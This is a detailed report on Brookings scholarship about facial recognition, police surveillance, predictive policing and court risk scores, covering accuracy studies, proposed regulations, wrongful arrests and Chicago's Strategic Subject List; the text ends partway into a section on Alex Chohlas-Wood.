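# Brookings scholarship on facial recognition, surveillance and predictive policing

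## What did Brookings publish, and how do these technologies work?

The Brookings Institution is a nonprofit research organisation in Washington that publishes policy studies under the names of individual scholars. Between 2019 and 2022, its staff and outside contributors wrote several papers on facial recognition, the algorithms that police and courts use to forecast crime, and the sale of Chinese surveillance systems abroad. Brookings itself takes no position on these subjects, and each paper carries a notice that its conclusions are solely those of its authors.

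Facial recognition software turns a face image into a numerical template and compares it with other templates to establish identity. Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, and courts use related scoring tools to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Facial recognition was already in ordinary use when these papers appeared. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in 2021 that about 20 of the 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers used it.

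### The papers and their funding

In date order, the main papers are:

- August 2019: Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole, in *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, compared the Chinese and Russian tools for watching and manipulating populations, and the spread of those tools to other countries.
- Late 2019: Darrell West, in *10 actions that will protect people from facial recognition software*, proposed safeguards for police and business use.
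- Early 2020: Rashawn Ray, in *5 questions policymakers should ask about facial recognition, law enforcement, and algorithmic bias*, wrote for legislators who have to decide what police may buy.
- April 2020: Sheena Chestnut Greitens, in *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, asked why cities and countries adopt Chinese police platforms.
- June 2020: Alex Chohlas-Wood wrote on the risk scores that judges see before they decide on bail or release.
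- April 2022: Nicol Turner Lee and Caitlin Chin, in *Police surveillance and facial recognition*, made the case for a federal privacy law, with the effects of surveillance on communities of color as their main concern.
- June 2022: Dahlia Peterson and Samantha Hoffman, in *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption*, returned to exports and to the international standards behind them.

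West, Ray and Chohlas-Wood wrote for the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. The three papers on exports came from the Foreign Policy program. Turner Lee was a fellow in the Governance Studies department when she spoke at a Brookings event on Chinese technology in May 2020. She and Chin first presented their paper at a meeting of the American Bar Association. Brookings also published shorter pieces in addition to these seven, including a 2021 commentary, *Mandating fairness and accuracy assessments for law enforcement facial recognition systems*.

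Several donors behind this work had a commercial interest in its subject. Microsoft supported the Initiative, according to the notices on West's and Ray's papers, and Ray's also lists Amazon as a general donor to Brookings. According to the notice on Turner Lee and Chin's paper, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft all gave Brookings "general, unrestricted support". Amazon had licensed its Rekognition software to police, and Google sold a doorbell camera with built-in face recognition. In 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft each pledged to stop selling facial recognition to police, either temporarily or permanently.

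Brookings states that its findings "are not influenced by any donation", and the papers give this some support. Turner Lee and Chin criticise Amazon for keeping Rekognition out of a 2018 government accuracy test while police were using it. They also object to arrangements that let almost 2,000 police agencies ask owners of Amazon's Ring doorbells for video without a warrant, and they call the companies' voluntary sales halts insufficient. Ray, writing for the Initiative that Microsoft funded, reports that Rekognition wrongly labelled professional athletes in Boston as criminals. West's paper for the same Initiative criticises no vendor by name. Open criticism of a donor is good evidence against crude influence, but weaker evidence about subtler kinds, such as influence on which remedies researchers treat as realistic.

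### From a face to a match

A facial recognition system first detects the face in an image. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that Peterson and Hoffman call a "faceprint". The software compares two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score is at or above the threshold that the operator or vendor has set, the software counts the pair as a match.

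The network learns to do this from very large collections of labelled photographs. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, describes the process in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). Developers feed the network pairs of images, and the training procedure adjusts its tens of millions of parameters to raise the similarity score when both images show the same person and lower it when they show different people. After enough pairs, the network produces usable templates for people who were never in the training photographs, which is why police can use it to search for a stranger. Because the network learns from examples, one trained on few faces from some group may be poor at telling members of that group apart.

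Raising the threshold reduces false positives (matches between two different people) but increases false negatives (failures to match two images of one person), and no setting eliminates both. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of mugshots, the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%, although Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that the problem was a product with a dangerous default and little guidance. Both points seem right, since a police department could just as easily leave the default in place.

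The same templates serve two tasks. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether a face matches a claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone or presents a passport. A false negative here is a nuisance that a second attempt usually fixes. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database (the "gallery") for the person in an image. A false positive in this task can put the wrong person under suspicion, and it becomes more likely as the gallery grows.

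Facial analysis is a separate technology that is often also called facial recognition. It estimates attributes such as gender, age or emotion from a single image, without comparing templates or identifying anyone. Its error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often police software will identify the wrong person.

Police detectives mostly use identification without a threshold. *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, by the Policing Project, describes how an officer takes an image from a security camera, a phone or social media, submits it to a database of mugshots or driving-licence photographs, and receives a list of possible matches to review. The software may return, say, 50 candidates even if the suspect is not in the database. The officer then has to choose among 50 people who resemble each other. People are bad at recognising unfamiliar faces, are worse with faces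 of other races, and tend to trust a machine's results.

### Why a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms

Live surveillance does use a threshold, and the arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Suppose a stadium camera scans 50,000 faces, and 20 of those people are on a police watchlist. The system falsely flags 0.1% of the people who are not on the list and correctly flags 90% of those who are.

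- False alerts: 49,980 × 0.001 ≈ 50.
- True alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18.
- Share of alerts that are right: 18 ÷ (18 + 50) ≈ 26%.

So a system that wrongly flags only one innocent passer-by in a thousand still sends officers to the wrong person about three times out of four, because so few people in the crowd are wanted. If only two of the 50,000 were on the list, fewer than 4% of the same software's alerts would be right. Cutting the false-alert rate tenfold would raise the share of correct alerts in the original example to about 78%, provided the hit rate held, but a stricter threshold normally reduces hits too. Judging a claim that a system is "99.9% accurate" therefore requires knowing how many people it will scan and how many of them police are looking for.

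### The two studies behind the bias argument

Brookings authors relied on two studies when they wrote that facial recognition treats groups unequally. The earlier one, "Gender Shades" by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, published in February 2018, tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, on photographs of people with lighter and darker skin. Turner Lee and Chin report that the products misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of images of darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% of images of lighter-skinned men.

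Gender Shades tested whether software could classify faces as male or female. This is facial analysis, and the study did not measure errors in identifying people. Ray correctly describes the finding as a misclassification of gender, but places it in a paragraph on the accuracy of police facial recognition. The 2021 Brookings commentary goes further and presents the study as demonstrating error rates in "facial recognition systems". The confusion was common enough that government scientists complained about it in print. Gender Shades gave good reason to suspect similar faults in other face software and prompted people to look for them, but it could not show how often police searches fail.

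The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested facial recognition itself. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings.

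False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In one-to-one tests on good portraits, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although a number of algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and the old and the very young had more than the middle-aged. On American mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians and were also raised for Black and Asian people.

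False negatives differed much less, usually by a factor below three, and followed a different pattern. On mugshots, Asian and American Indian faces had the most missed matches and Black faces had the fewest. Grother and colleagues caution that this pattern may reflect the time between photographs, since ageing causes many misses. On the lower-quality border images, however, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had more misses.

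Some of the Brookings summaries oversimplify the original. Turner Lee and Chin write that American algorithms were more likely to return false positives or false negatives for Black, Asian and Native American people than for white people. This is right for false positives, but it is wrong about Black people for false negatives on mugshots. Ray writes that accuracy was lower for Black people than for white people, which merges the two kinds of error. This does little to weaken their main concern about wrongful arrests, because those arrests begin with false positives, and the disparity in false positives was large.

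In the stadium, such a disparity could mean a false-alert rate of 1% for a tenth of the crowd and 0.1% for everyone else. Those 5,000 people would trigger about 50 false alerts and the other 45,000 about 45, so a tenth of the crowd would face more than half of the mistaken stops.

Two of NIST's findings qualify that picture. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million mugshots, NIST found more false positives for Black women, but it detected no difference in some algorithms, and the fairest were also among the most accurate. A careful buyer could have avoided much of the problem as early as 2019. And when a detective's search returns a fixed list of 50 candidates, unequal false-positive rates don't change the list's length, and the outcome depends on the reviewer's judgement. Turner Lee and Chin also point out that heavier policing has left Black and Latino people overrepresented in mugshot databases,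 so they are more often there to be picked by mistake.

### Accuracy now

NIST still runs these tests, and the scores have improved much since the early rounds. FAS reports that the best error rate in searches of a large mugshot gallery fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. In searches of a gallery of 1.6 million, the leading system missed a person who was in it about once in 2,000 searches, at a threshold that gave a false match in about one search in 300. By March 2026 the best one-to-one algorithm missed a genuine match one time in 500, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million comparisons of mugshots. In August 2026 the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million identities, and had cut its errors in the visa and border test by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

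The gaps between groups have not closed at the same pace. FAS found that among the ten best one-to-one algorithms, false positives were on average about 23 times as frequent for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as frequent for women as for men. The largest ratio for the top system was 358, between West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Small samples and mislabelled visa photographs may inflate such figures. The chief scientist of one leading company told FAS that the ratio between racial groups is closer to 1.5 in practice, but that estimate comes from a seller and was given without published data. Some vendors have reduced the disparity over successive versions while others have let it grow, which suggests that design choices affect it.

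All of these scores come from fairly good photographs. The system that leads on mugshots misses about one match in 30 when it compares images from an unattended kiosk with visa portraits, roughly 18 times its error rate on mugshots. The Policing Project puts the multiple at seven for the best algorithm on webcam-quality images. The 2021 Brookings commentary cites a miss rate of 0.1% for the best algorithm on high-quality images and rates as high as 20% on the kind of image captured in real settings, but it does not say whether one algorithm produced both figures.

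Surveillance stills are usually worse than any of these. The face may be small, turned away, badly lit or half covered, and FAS expects identification in such conditions to produce errors "many orders of magnitude" more often than verification in tightly controlled conditions. Nobody has a firm number, since NIST used no surveillance video in its 2019 study and researchers lack a large collection of poor-quality images labeled with each person's identity and demographic group.

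## What rules did Brookings authors propose for facial recognition?

Brookings authors disagreed about whether police should keep using facial recognition while its faults remained. Darrell West supported continued use with safeguards, while Rashawn Ray wanted to delay full-scale use until pilot projects had produced evidence. Later papers covered compulsory testing and privacy law.

### West's ten actions

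West considers facial recognition a dual-use technology. People fear it as a tool of mass surveillance, but it has also located missing people and helped the visually impaired. His ten actions are meant to reduce the dangers while keeping the benefits.

| Aim | Action | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data | Limit storage time | Anyone who records images |
| | Share images only for a justified reason | Companies and state licensing agencies |
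| | Blur or destroy footage of bystanders | Mainly police with body cameras |
| Notice and consent | Post notices in public areas | Companies and government agencies |
| | Get consent before using faces in marketing | Businesses |
| Testing and certification | Set accuracy standards | Police, employers and vendors |
| | Obtain third-party assessments | Vendors and users |
| | Write technical standards | Vendors |
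| | Certify particular uses | Vendors |
| | Test on representative data in field conditions | Vendors and testing bodies |

The marketing rule would apply only to businesses, which would need a customer's prior agreement (an "opt-in") before linking their face to a commercial profile for advertising. Most of the other actions concern stored images or the software itself. West sets no rule on when police may run a search, for which crimes, or what further evidence they need before an arrest, although those decisions largely determine what happens to someone the software wrongly matches.

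West suggests that people judge facial recognition by where it is used, and cites a 2018 survey he oversaw. According to the Brookings Institution's *Brookings survey finds 50 percent of people are unfavorable to facial recognition*, 2,000 adult internet users answered online, through a platform that Google donated. Of these, 41% viewed its use to protect students in schools favourably and 38% unfavourably. Support was lower for its use in stadiums (33%), in airports (31%) and to prevent theft in shops (27%), which half viewed unfavourably.

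The three-point lead for schools could be chance in a sample of that size. Each question also named both a place and a benefit, so the answers don't separate the two. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2018) read the same numbers as a warning, since no use won majority support. When Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, asked about strict government limits, 26% wanted them, and only 18% did if the limits would reduce public safety. Pew Research Center's *Public more likely to see facial recognition use by police as good* later put support for use in shops at roughly half. Attitudes vary with the setting, but the percentages differ too much between surveys to settle where a legal line should go. West's paper omits the finding most relevant to police, which is that 50% wanted limits on police use and 26% did not.

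Two of West's factual claims are wrong. The first is that federated learning "ensures that data never leaves the camera itself". Federated learning is a way of training a model in which each device improves a shared model using its own data, then sends its parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. This avoids pooling the training images, but it doesn't stop a camera's owner from storing footage for years or sending an image of a face to a police database for comparison.

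West also cites a Cardiff University study as finding thousands of false positives "in Australia", but the study was of police in Wales. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) followed the force's use of live cameras at sporting and other events. The system produced 2,900 possible matches, of which police operators confirmed 144 and classed 2,755 as false. But the share of correct matches rose from 3% at the 2017 Champions League final to 46% at later Six Nations rugby matches, after the force installed a newer algorithm and its operators learned the settings. West reports the overall number of false positives but not this improvement. He also omits the finding that even the newer software rejected more than two-thirds of the still images officers submitted in ordinary detective work, because their quality was too poor.

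West does not specify the main numbers. He writes that storage periods should vary with the use and that accuracy in policing "should be very high". This is reasonable, but a legislator who accepted all ten actions would still have to decide whether police could keep footage for a day or for five years, and much of the political disagreement is about that choice.

### Pause, test or ban

In *5 questions policymakers should ask about facial recognition*, Ray opposed letting AI help make decisions in criminal cases until its accuracy improves. He proposed a moratorium on full-scale use while researchers, perhaps at a university, compared the outcomes of police pilots with those of existing methods. This was milder than the bans that San Francisco and Oakland had adopted, because pilots could continue. For South Wales, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police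 falling over time* reports a cost of more than £3.5 million over seven years and 93 arrests, but judging that result requires a similar comparison with what the same money would have achieved in ordinary policing.

Ray proposes five questions for legislators to ask police and companies. Has the community heard about the technology and had a chance to comment? What safeguards ensure that it works and that officers use it properly? How will its makers guard against bias? How will privacy protection go beyond consent? Can AI improve police training?

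The fifth question concerns virtual-reality exercises and has little to do with controlling surveillance. The answers to the other four would be useful, but Ray rarely says which ones should lead a city to refuse. He is most specific on bias: companies would have to show, on representative samples, that their software performs similarly across race and gender. His condition for ending the moratorium also lacks a numerical threshold. Mugshot searches have since become much more accurate, so a vendor could say the condition has been met, while a critic could point to the lack of good evidence on surveillance stills.

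Daniel Ho, Emily Black, Maneesh Agrawala and colleagues (2020), in *How regulators can get facial recognition technology right*, explained why laboratory scores are a poor guide to how the software performs in police work. Software trained on clear, well-lit photographs does worse on body-camera footage, a problem they call "domain shift". Organisations also use identical software differently, which they call "institutional shift". For example, one police department may require a higher confidence threshold than its neighbour and reach the opposite conclusion about the same suspect.

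To address domain shift, Ho and colleagues recommend that vendors disclose their training and test images, or at least a large random sample. Buyers would test the software on their own images, withholding some from the vendor, and would set the required scores before deployment. Vendors would document each new version, and major changes could trigger recertification. For institutional shift, Ho and colleagues recommend A/B tests, which show whether people trust the software too much by comparing the decisions they make with and without it.

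This proposal comes closest of all the testing proposals to the way detectives work, because it measures the reviewer as well as the algorithm. Its weakness is that publishing training photographs would expose the faces of people who may never have agreed to their use. Ho and colleagues called a moratorium on facial recognition in criminal justice "laudable", but expected deployment to continue elsewhere and wanted standards in the meantime.

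Mark MacCarthy's 2021 Brookings commentary proposed requiring vendors to submit their facial recognition software to NIST for testing, and requiring NIST to publish the results, before anyone could sell the software to police or put it into service. If Congress did not pass such a law, the administration could make federal funding and access to the FBI's database conditional on participation. MacCarthy conceded that a NIST test alone is a low bar, and he wanted existing bans to stay until good rules were in place.

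MacCarthy also proposed a numerical limit, which West and Ray did not. Borrowing the "80% test" from US employment law, he suggested that accuracy should differ by no more than 20% between groups. The effect depends on whether regulators apply the limit to accuracy or to error rates. Suppose software produces false matches in 0.1% of comparisons for one group and 1% for another. Its accuracy is 99.9% for the first group and 99% for the second, so it passes easily, even though the second group's false match rate is ten times the first's. If regulators applied the limit to error rates instead, many algorithms would fail, because NIST often found tenfold gaps.

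If software fails, MacCarthy suggests using different thresholds for different groups. But the system would then need to classify an unknown suspect by race before searching, and the change would not affect the usual detective's search, which has no threshold.

Supporters of a ban object to surveillance as well as errors. The ACLU of Massachusetts argued that face recognition, combined with widespread cameras, would end anonymity in public and let the government record people's movements and associations. On this view, more accurate software makes the harm worse, so accuracy tests can't answer the objection. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *Facial Recognition Technology*, replied that a complete ban is unachievable because people value the convenience, and that much criticism is outdated or confuses facial recognition with facial analysis. Critics did confuse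 the two, as the use of Gender Shades showed. But correcting that mistake doesn't establish the CSIS view that the remaining risks are "small", and it doesn't address the concern about anonymity.

### The Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act

In November 2019, Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, proposed a middle course, a bill that would have required federal officers to get a warrant, based on probable cause, before using facial recognition to track a person in public for more than 72 hours. Warrants would have lasted up to 30 days, and officers could have acted without one in an emergency. Agencies would also have had to work with NIST on accuracy testing, and Congress would have received annual figures on court orders and misidentifications.

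Senators Coons and Lee explained their choices to West and Turner Lee at a Brookings event that December, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *How to Build Guardrails for Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). The Supreme Court had ruled against the government over 28 days of GPS tracking in one case and 127 days of phone-location records in another, but had not said exactly when tracking becomes a search. Coons called 72 hours "an opening position". Senator Lee joked that a law professor had taught him to draw every difficult line at seven, and that they had added a two to get 72. He argued against a moratorium, saying that testing and reporting would fix the biases while the technology was in use. Coons added that a total ban would prevent it from improving.

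Turner Lee asked what would happen to the data once surveillance ended, and how the bill would protect protesters. Coons agreed that data minimisation (collecting and keeping only what a stated purpose needs) was important, but didn't name a deletion rule in the bill. Lee answered that a warrant requirement would remove the temptation to watch people at random. Such a requirement covers prolonged tracking of a chosen person, but identifying everyone at a single demonstration takes far less than 72 hours.

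Ray called the bill commendable but said police could get around it by repeatedly stopping short of 72 hours or by claiming that national security was at stake. Reason's *Senators Introduce Bill To Limit Facial Recognition Technology* pointed out that officers could still use the software to identify people, its ordinary use in criminal investigations. Turner Lee and Chin added that the bill did not apply to state and local police. The last action listed in LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act of 2019* (2019) is the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

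### Turner Lee and Chin's case for a privacy law

The difficulty of reaching local police led Turner Lee and Chin to an indirect remedy. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Police get much of their surveillance capacity from companies. Clearview AI, which copies photographs from websites and sells searches of them, had about 10 billion images in 2021, against the FBI's 640 million. Government agencies also sent Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft more than 112,000 legal requests for data in the first half of 2020, and the companies complied with about 85%.
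2. Congress has limited means of controlling state and local police.
3. Congress can regulate how companies collect, keep and share data.
4. A federal privacy law for companies would therefore reduce what every police force can obtain, including local ones.

Brookings authors proposed a law that would let people see and delete the data that companies hold about them. It would limit data collection and storage to what the original business purpose requires, and make companies audit their algorithms for unequal effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would study biometric data and write rules for it.

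The evidence for the first premise is strong. The second is true of direct commands, but Congress can also attach conditions to funding, as MacCarthy proposed. The conclusion holds best for data that companies collect for some other reason, such as a phone app's location records. It holds less well for Clearview, whose business is identifying faces. A rule limiting data to its original purpose would restrain such a company only if the law also required consent to collect the photographs. A right to deletion helps only people who know about the database and request deletion.

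Police mugshots, state driving-licence photographs and body-camera footage would all remain, because governments hold them. So would the racial imbalance in the mugshot databases.

Turner Lee and Chin also argue that police could use a nearly perfect system in ways that reproduce racial disparities. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 people who have committed the same minor offence, and police run searches for 80 of them in one and 20 in the other. Even software that never made a mistake would lead to four times as many arrests in the first. Only rules on how police choose their targets would change that. Beyond privacy law, Turner Lee and Chin commend a framework from Georgetown University researchers under which a trained examiner could search for a person in surveillance footage only if officers reasonably suspected that person of a felony. They also recommend reviews of how federal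 agencies' use of facial recognition affects marginalised groups.

### Wrongful arrests and the 2024 testimony

Turner Lee (2024), in *Statement of Nicol Turner Lee*, told the US Commission on Civil Rights that police were known to have wrongly arrested six people, all of them Black, after false matches. Michael Oliver had tattoos that the man in the Detroit video lacked. Nijeer Parks spent at least ten days in jail in New Jersey, although he had been 30 miles away when the crime occurred. Alonzo Sawyer spent nine days in custody in Maryland before police identified another suspect, who was seven inches shorter and 20 years younger. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff while she was pregnant, although the woman in the image was not.

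Six cases that came to light through lawsuits and reporters cannot be used to calculate an error rate, since nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many mistakes stayed hidden, but they do show why the errors were not caught. Turner Lee blames much of this on police procedure. In Robert Williams's case, Detroit officers showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had not seen the theft. Even a real eyewitness's identification is weak confirmation after a search, because the software has picked out someone who resembles the culprit. Oliver's accuser was a witness and still chose the wrong man from a line-up.

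The earlier proposals would have done little for these people. The Warrant Act covered federal agents who tracked someone for days, while these arrests followed local investigations of past crimes. A privacy law for companies would not have applied to the licence photograph that matched Parks. Ho and colleagues' tests of human reviewers might have exposed the weakness, but they would have helped only if police acted on the results.

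Turner Lee asked for a national standard on police use of facial recognition and suggested possibly prohibiting it for low-level or nonviolent offences. Prosecutors would have to tell the defence when it had been used, and public defenders could run their own searches for evidence of innocence. In 2018, a Florida appeal court had ruled that the defendant Willie Allen Lynch had no right to see the other four candidates the software had returned. She also proposed a fund for victims, since it was unclear who should pay for legal fees and lost work.

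### The law in 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on police facial recognition. In September 2026 five Democrats reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which would stop federal agencies from using such systems unless Congress explicitly authorised them (Kimery 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). It would also make some federal grants to states depend on the states having matching bans (Mills 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). The 2021 version had a similar condition, so Turner Lee and Chin were wrong to write that that bill would not affect local police.

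Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to share its facial recognition tool with thousands of local officers. Congress could restrict this sharing directly, because the tool belongs to a federal agency.

States have gone further. CSIS found around 2021 that Washington barred police from treating a match as probable cause without other evidence, and that Utah limited searches to felonies and violent crimes. Massachusetts required a judge's approval and required local requests to go through a few state agencies. Washington's rule addresses the wrongful arrests most directly, as long as police cannot count a line-up built from the match as other evidence.

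Courts may impose a similar rule elsewhere. Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* reported in November 2026 that the judge had denied qualified immunity to a detective who arrested an innocent man solely because of a match. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages claims unless they violated a clearly established right. The ruling does not bind the whole country, but it gives police a financial reason to corroborate matches. The ACLU brought two more wrongful-arrest suits in 2026, in Maryland and Florida.

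The most important federal action on businesses' use of facial recognition came from the FTC. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and had done so more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The settlement also required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, a stronger remedy than the notices and opt-ins West proposed for businesses. But it bound only one company, and local legislators are still writing general rules. Guerrero (2026), in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*, describes New York City bills that would restrict face and voice scans in businesses and homes.

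## What did Brookings authors say about predictive policing and risk scores?

Brookings authors also wrote about software that forecasts crime. American products such as PredPol and HunchLab forecast where crime will happen, while Chicago's Strategic Subject List forecast who would be involved. The authors wrote by far the most carefully about court risk scores, which can also estimate a defendant's chance of missing a hearing. Alex Chohlas-Wood (2020), in *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, names PredPol and HunchLab in one sentence and then turns to the courts. Ray's paper has a sentence on place forecasts and a short passage on Chicago. Nicol Turner Lee, Paul Resnick and Genie Barton (2019), in *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, wrote mainly about harm to consumers, such as harm from biased hiring software, and their criminal justice example is a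 court score. The fullest Brookings piece on predictive policing is a 2021 commentary by Ángel Díaz, a law lecturer, *Data-driven policing's threat to our constitutional rights*, which calls on police to scrap it. Díaz relies on other people's investigations, and none of these authors tested a forecasting system.

### Place forecasts and the feedback problem

PredPol's designers borrowed an idea from earthquake research. A burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The software uses the type, time and place of past incidents to mark areas on a map for officers to patrol.

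Predictive policing is a newer version of hot-spot policing, in which police concentrate on the areas with the most recorded crime. Ray reports that people wonder whether hot-spot policing is "simply racial profiling under a predictive policing name". Díaz makes the charge directly, arguing that past crime records reflect where police chose to look.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second, because police used to patrol the first more heavily. The department now has 100 patrols a month and divides them in proportion to the records. Each patrol makes one arrest.

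- In the first month, police make 60 arrests in one district and 40 in the other.
- The records now stand at 120 and 80, which is still 60% and 40%.
- The next month's patrols follow the same split, and so do the arrests.

The split never corrects itself, and each month's arrests seem to confirm the forecast. If the department sent every patrol to the district with the longer record, its share would rise to 80% after one month and 87% after two.

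The result depends on where the data come from. If the records came from victims, and each district's residents reported 50 crimes a month, the first district's share would fall to 55% after one month and 53% after two. PredPol used reported incidents, so the simplest form of the loop does not describe it well. Díaz replies that calls to the police can also reflect callers' prejudices. Rashida Richardson, a law scholar, argued more broadly in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) that because American cities are segregated, almost any data about places also carries information about race.

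Gizmodo found more than seven million PredPol predictions on an unsecured website, and The Markup (2021) examined those for 38 cities and counties. In *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, its reporters found that the software predicted more crime in areas with fewer white residents and in poorer areas. A deputy police chief in Elgin, which had stopped using PredPol, called this pattern "bias-by-proxy". The findings show which residents would face extra patrols, but determining whether the predictions were wrong would require a measure of crime that does not depend on police records or residents' reports.

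There is little strong evidence that forecasting where crime will happen reduces it. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) summarises a workshop held that year, at which Youngsub Lee of University College London described a review of 161 studies. Only six were strong field experiments, and one of those concerned traffic crashes. The effects found in the six ranged from none to moderate.

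In a Philadelphia experiment, the benefit of predictive policing depended on how police used the forecasts. Property crime fell by 31% where they sent marked cars to the predicted areas, but sending unmarked cars or only telling officers about the forecasts had no such effect. Violent crime did not change under any of the three approaches. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*.

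The R Street Institute also cites a 2023 analysis that found almost none of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime. Burglary is rare in any small area on any one shift, so a low match rate alone is weak evidence against the predictions. It would be more useful to compare them with areas picked by an experienced sergeant or from a simple map of recent crime.

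Díaz writes that the "only consistent track record" of these tools "is a string of scandals". The Philadelphia result counts against such a sweeping claim, but it does not address Díaz's objection that the same neighbourhoods always receive the extra policing. A department would need better evidence of benefit than this to justify that burden.

Several cities abandoned predictive policing. Los Angeles ended LASER, which combined forecasts of gun violence with scores for individuals, in 2019, and dropped PredPol in 2020 after its inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in 2020 and Oakland did so in 2021. But New York's police built their own forecasting algorithm, began using it in 2013 and were still using it in 2024, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

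### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Brennan Center, a legal research group, explains that Chicago's list was based on the idea that gun violence spreads through social networks somewhat like disease. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built a model to estimate who would shoot someone or be shot within 18 months. Ray describes it as predicting who might commit more crime after an arrest, which leaves out the potential victims.

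In a 2013 pilot, police commanders received a list of 426 people at the highest estimated risk. In *Predictions Put Into Practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood compared them with similar people not on the list. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Some officers may have used the list as a source of suspects.

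Hollywood later told the National Academies workshop that only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims in the list's first year had been on it. The list had 426 people on it, so their homicide rate was nearly 50 times the average in a city of about 2.7 million. Three deaths are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that the model found people in unusual danger. The list still missed more than 99% of the victims, and the police had no effective way to protect the people on it.

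The Chicago Police Department (2016) responded that this evaluation covered a program using the first version of the list, did not test the prediction model itself, and was out of date because the department had reached version five. All of that was true, but the city's inspector general found in *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) that nobody had evaluated versions two to five.

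By July 2018 the list had grown to 399,412 people, because the model scored everyone arrested in the previous four years. It could include someone arrested for a nonviolent misdemeanour but not a gunshot victim with no arrests. The scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019. One district commander thought about 95% of the people on the list were gang members or associates, but police records identified 16.3% as members.

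Ray reports that the inspector general concluded the software was unreliable and its data poor. By "unreliable," the inspector general meant that the scores were not a sound basis for police operations, and did not test how well they predicted shootings. Outright data errors affected only a small percentage of people. The more serious fault was that the model treated an arrest as evidence of a crime even if prosecutors had dropped the charge or a court had acquitted the person. Under police rules, someone who received a warning visit because of a score could face harsher charges at the next arrest.

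The visits could also cause harm directly. Díaz describes a man who said his neighbours took the repeated police visits to mean he was an informer, and who was shot at twice. Chicago shut the program down in November 2019.

### Why leaving out race can increase bias

Chicago's model did not use race. Ray writes that omitting race "may lead to more bias than including it", but does not explain how.

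Suppose police often arrest Black people for conduct that they overlook in white people. Two past arrests are then weaker evidence that a Black person will commit a violent crime than that a white person will. Say that 20% of Black people and 40% of white people with two arrests later commit a violent crime. If the groups are equal in size, a model that cannot use race will give everyone with two arrests a risk of 30%, which is too high for Black people and too low for white people. A model that included race could correct both scores.

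Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton report that women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model that ignores gender can overstate women's risk, which can lead to more of them being kept in jail.

The correction works only if the model is trained on a fair measure of later crime. If it is trained to predict future arrests, and police continue to arrest Black people more readily, including race could raise Black people's scores further, so Ray's "may" is important. American courts are also far more suspicious of government decisions based on race than of those based on gender.

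### Chohlas-Wood on court scores

Chohlas-Wood is more optimistic about algorithms than Ray or Díaz. The paper discloses that Chohlas-Wood helped design Patternizr, a New York police tool that finds related crimes, and a San Francisco system that hides race from prosecutors when they decide on charges.

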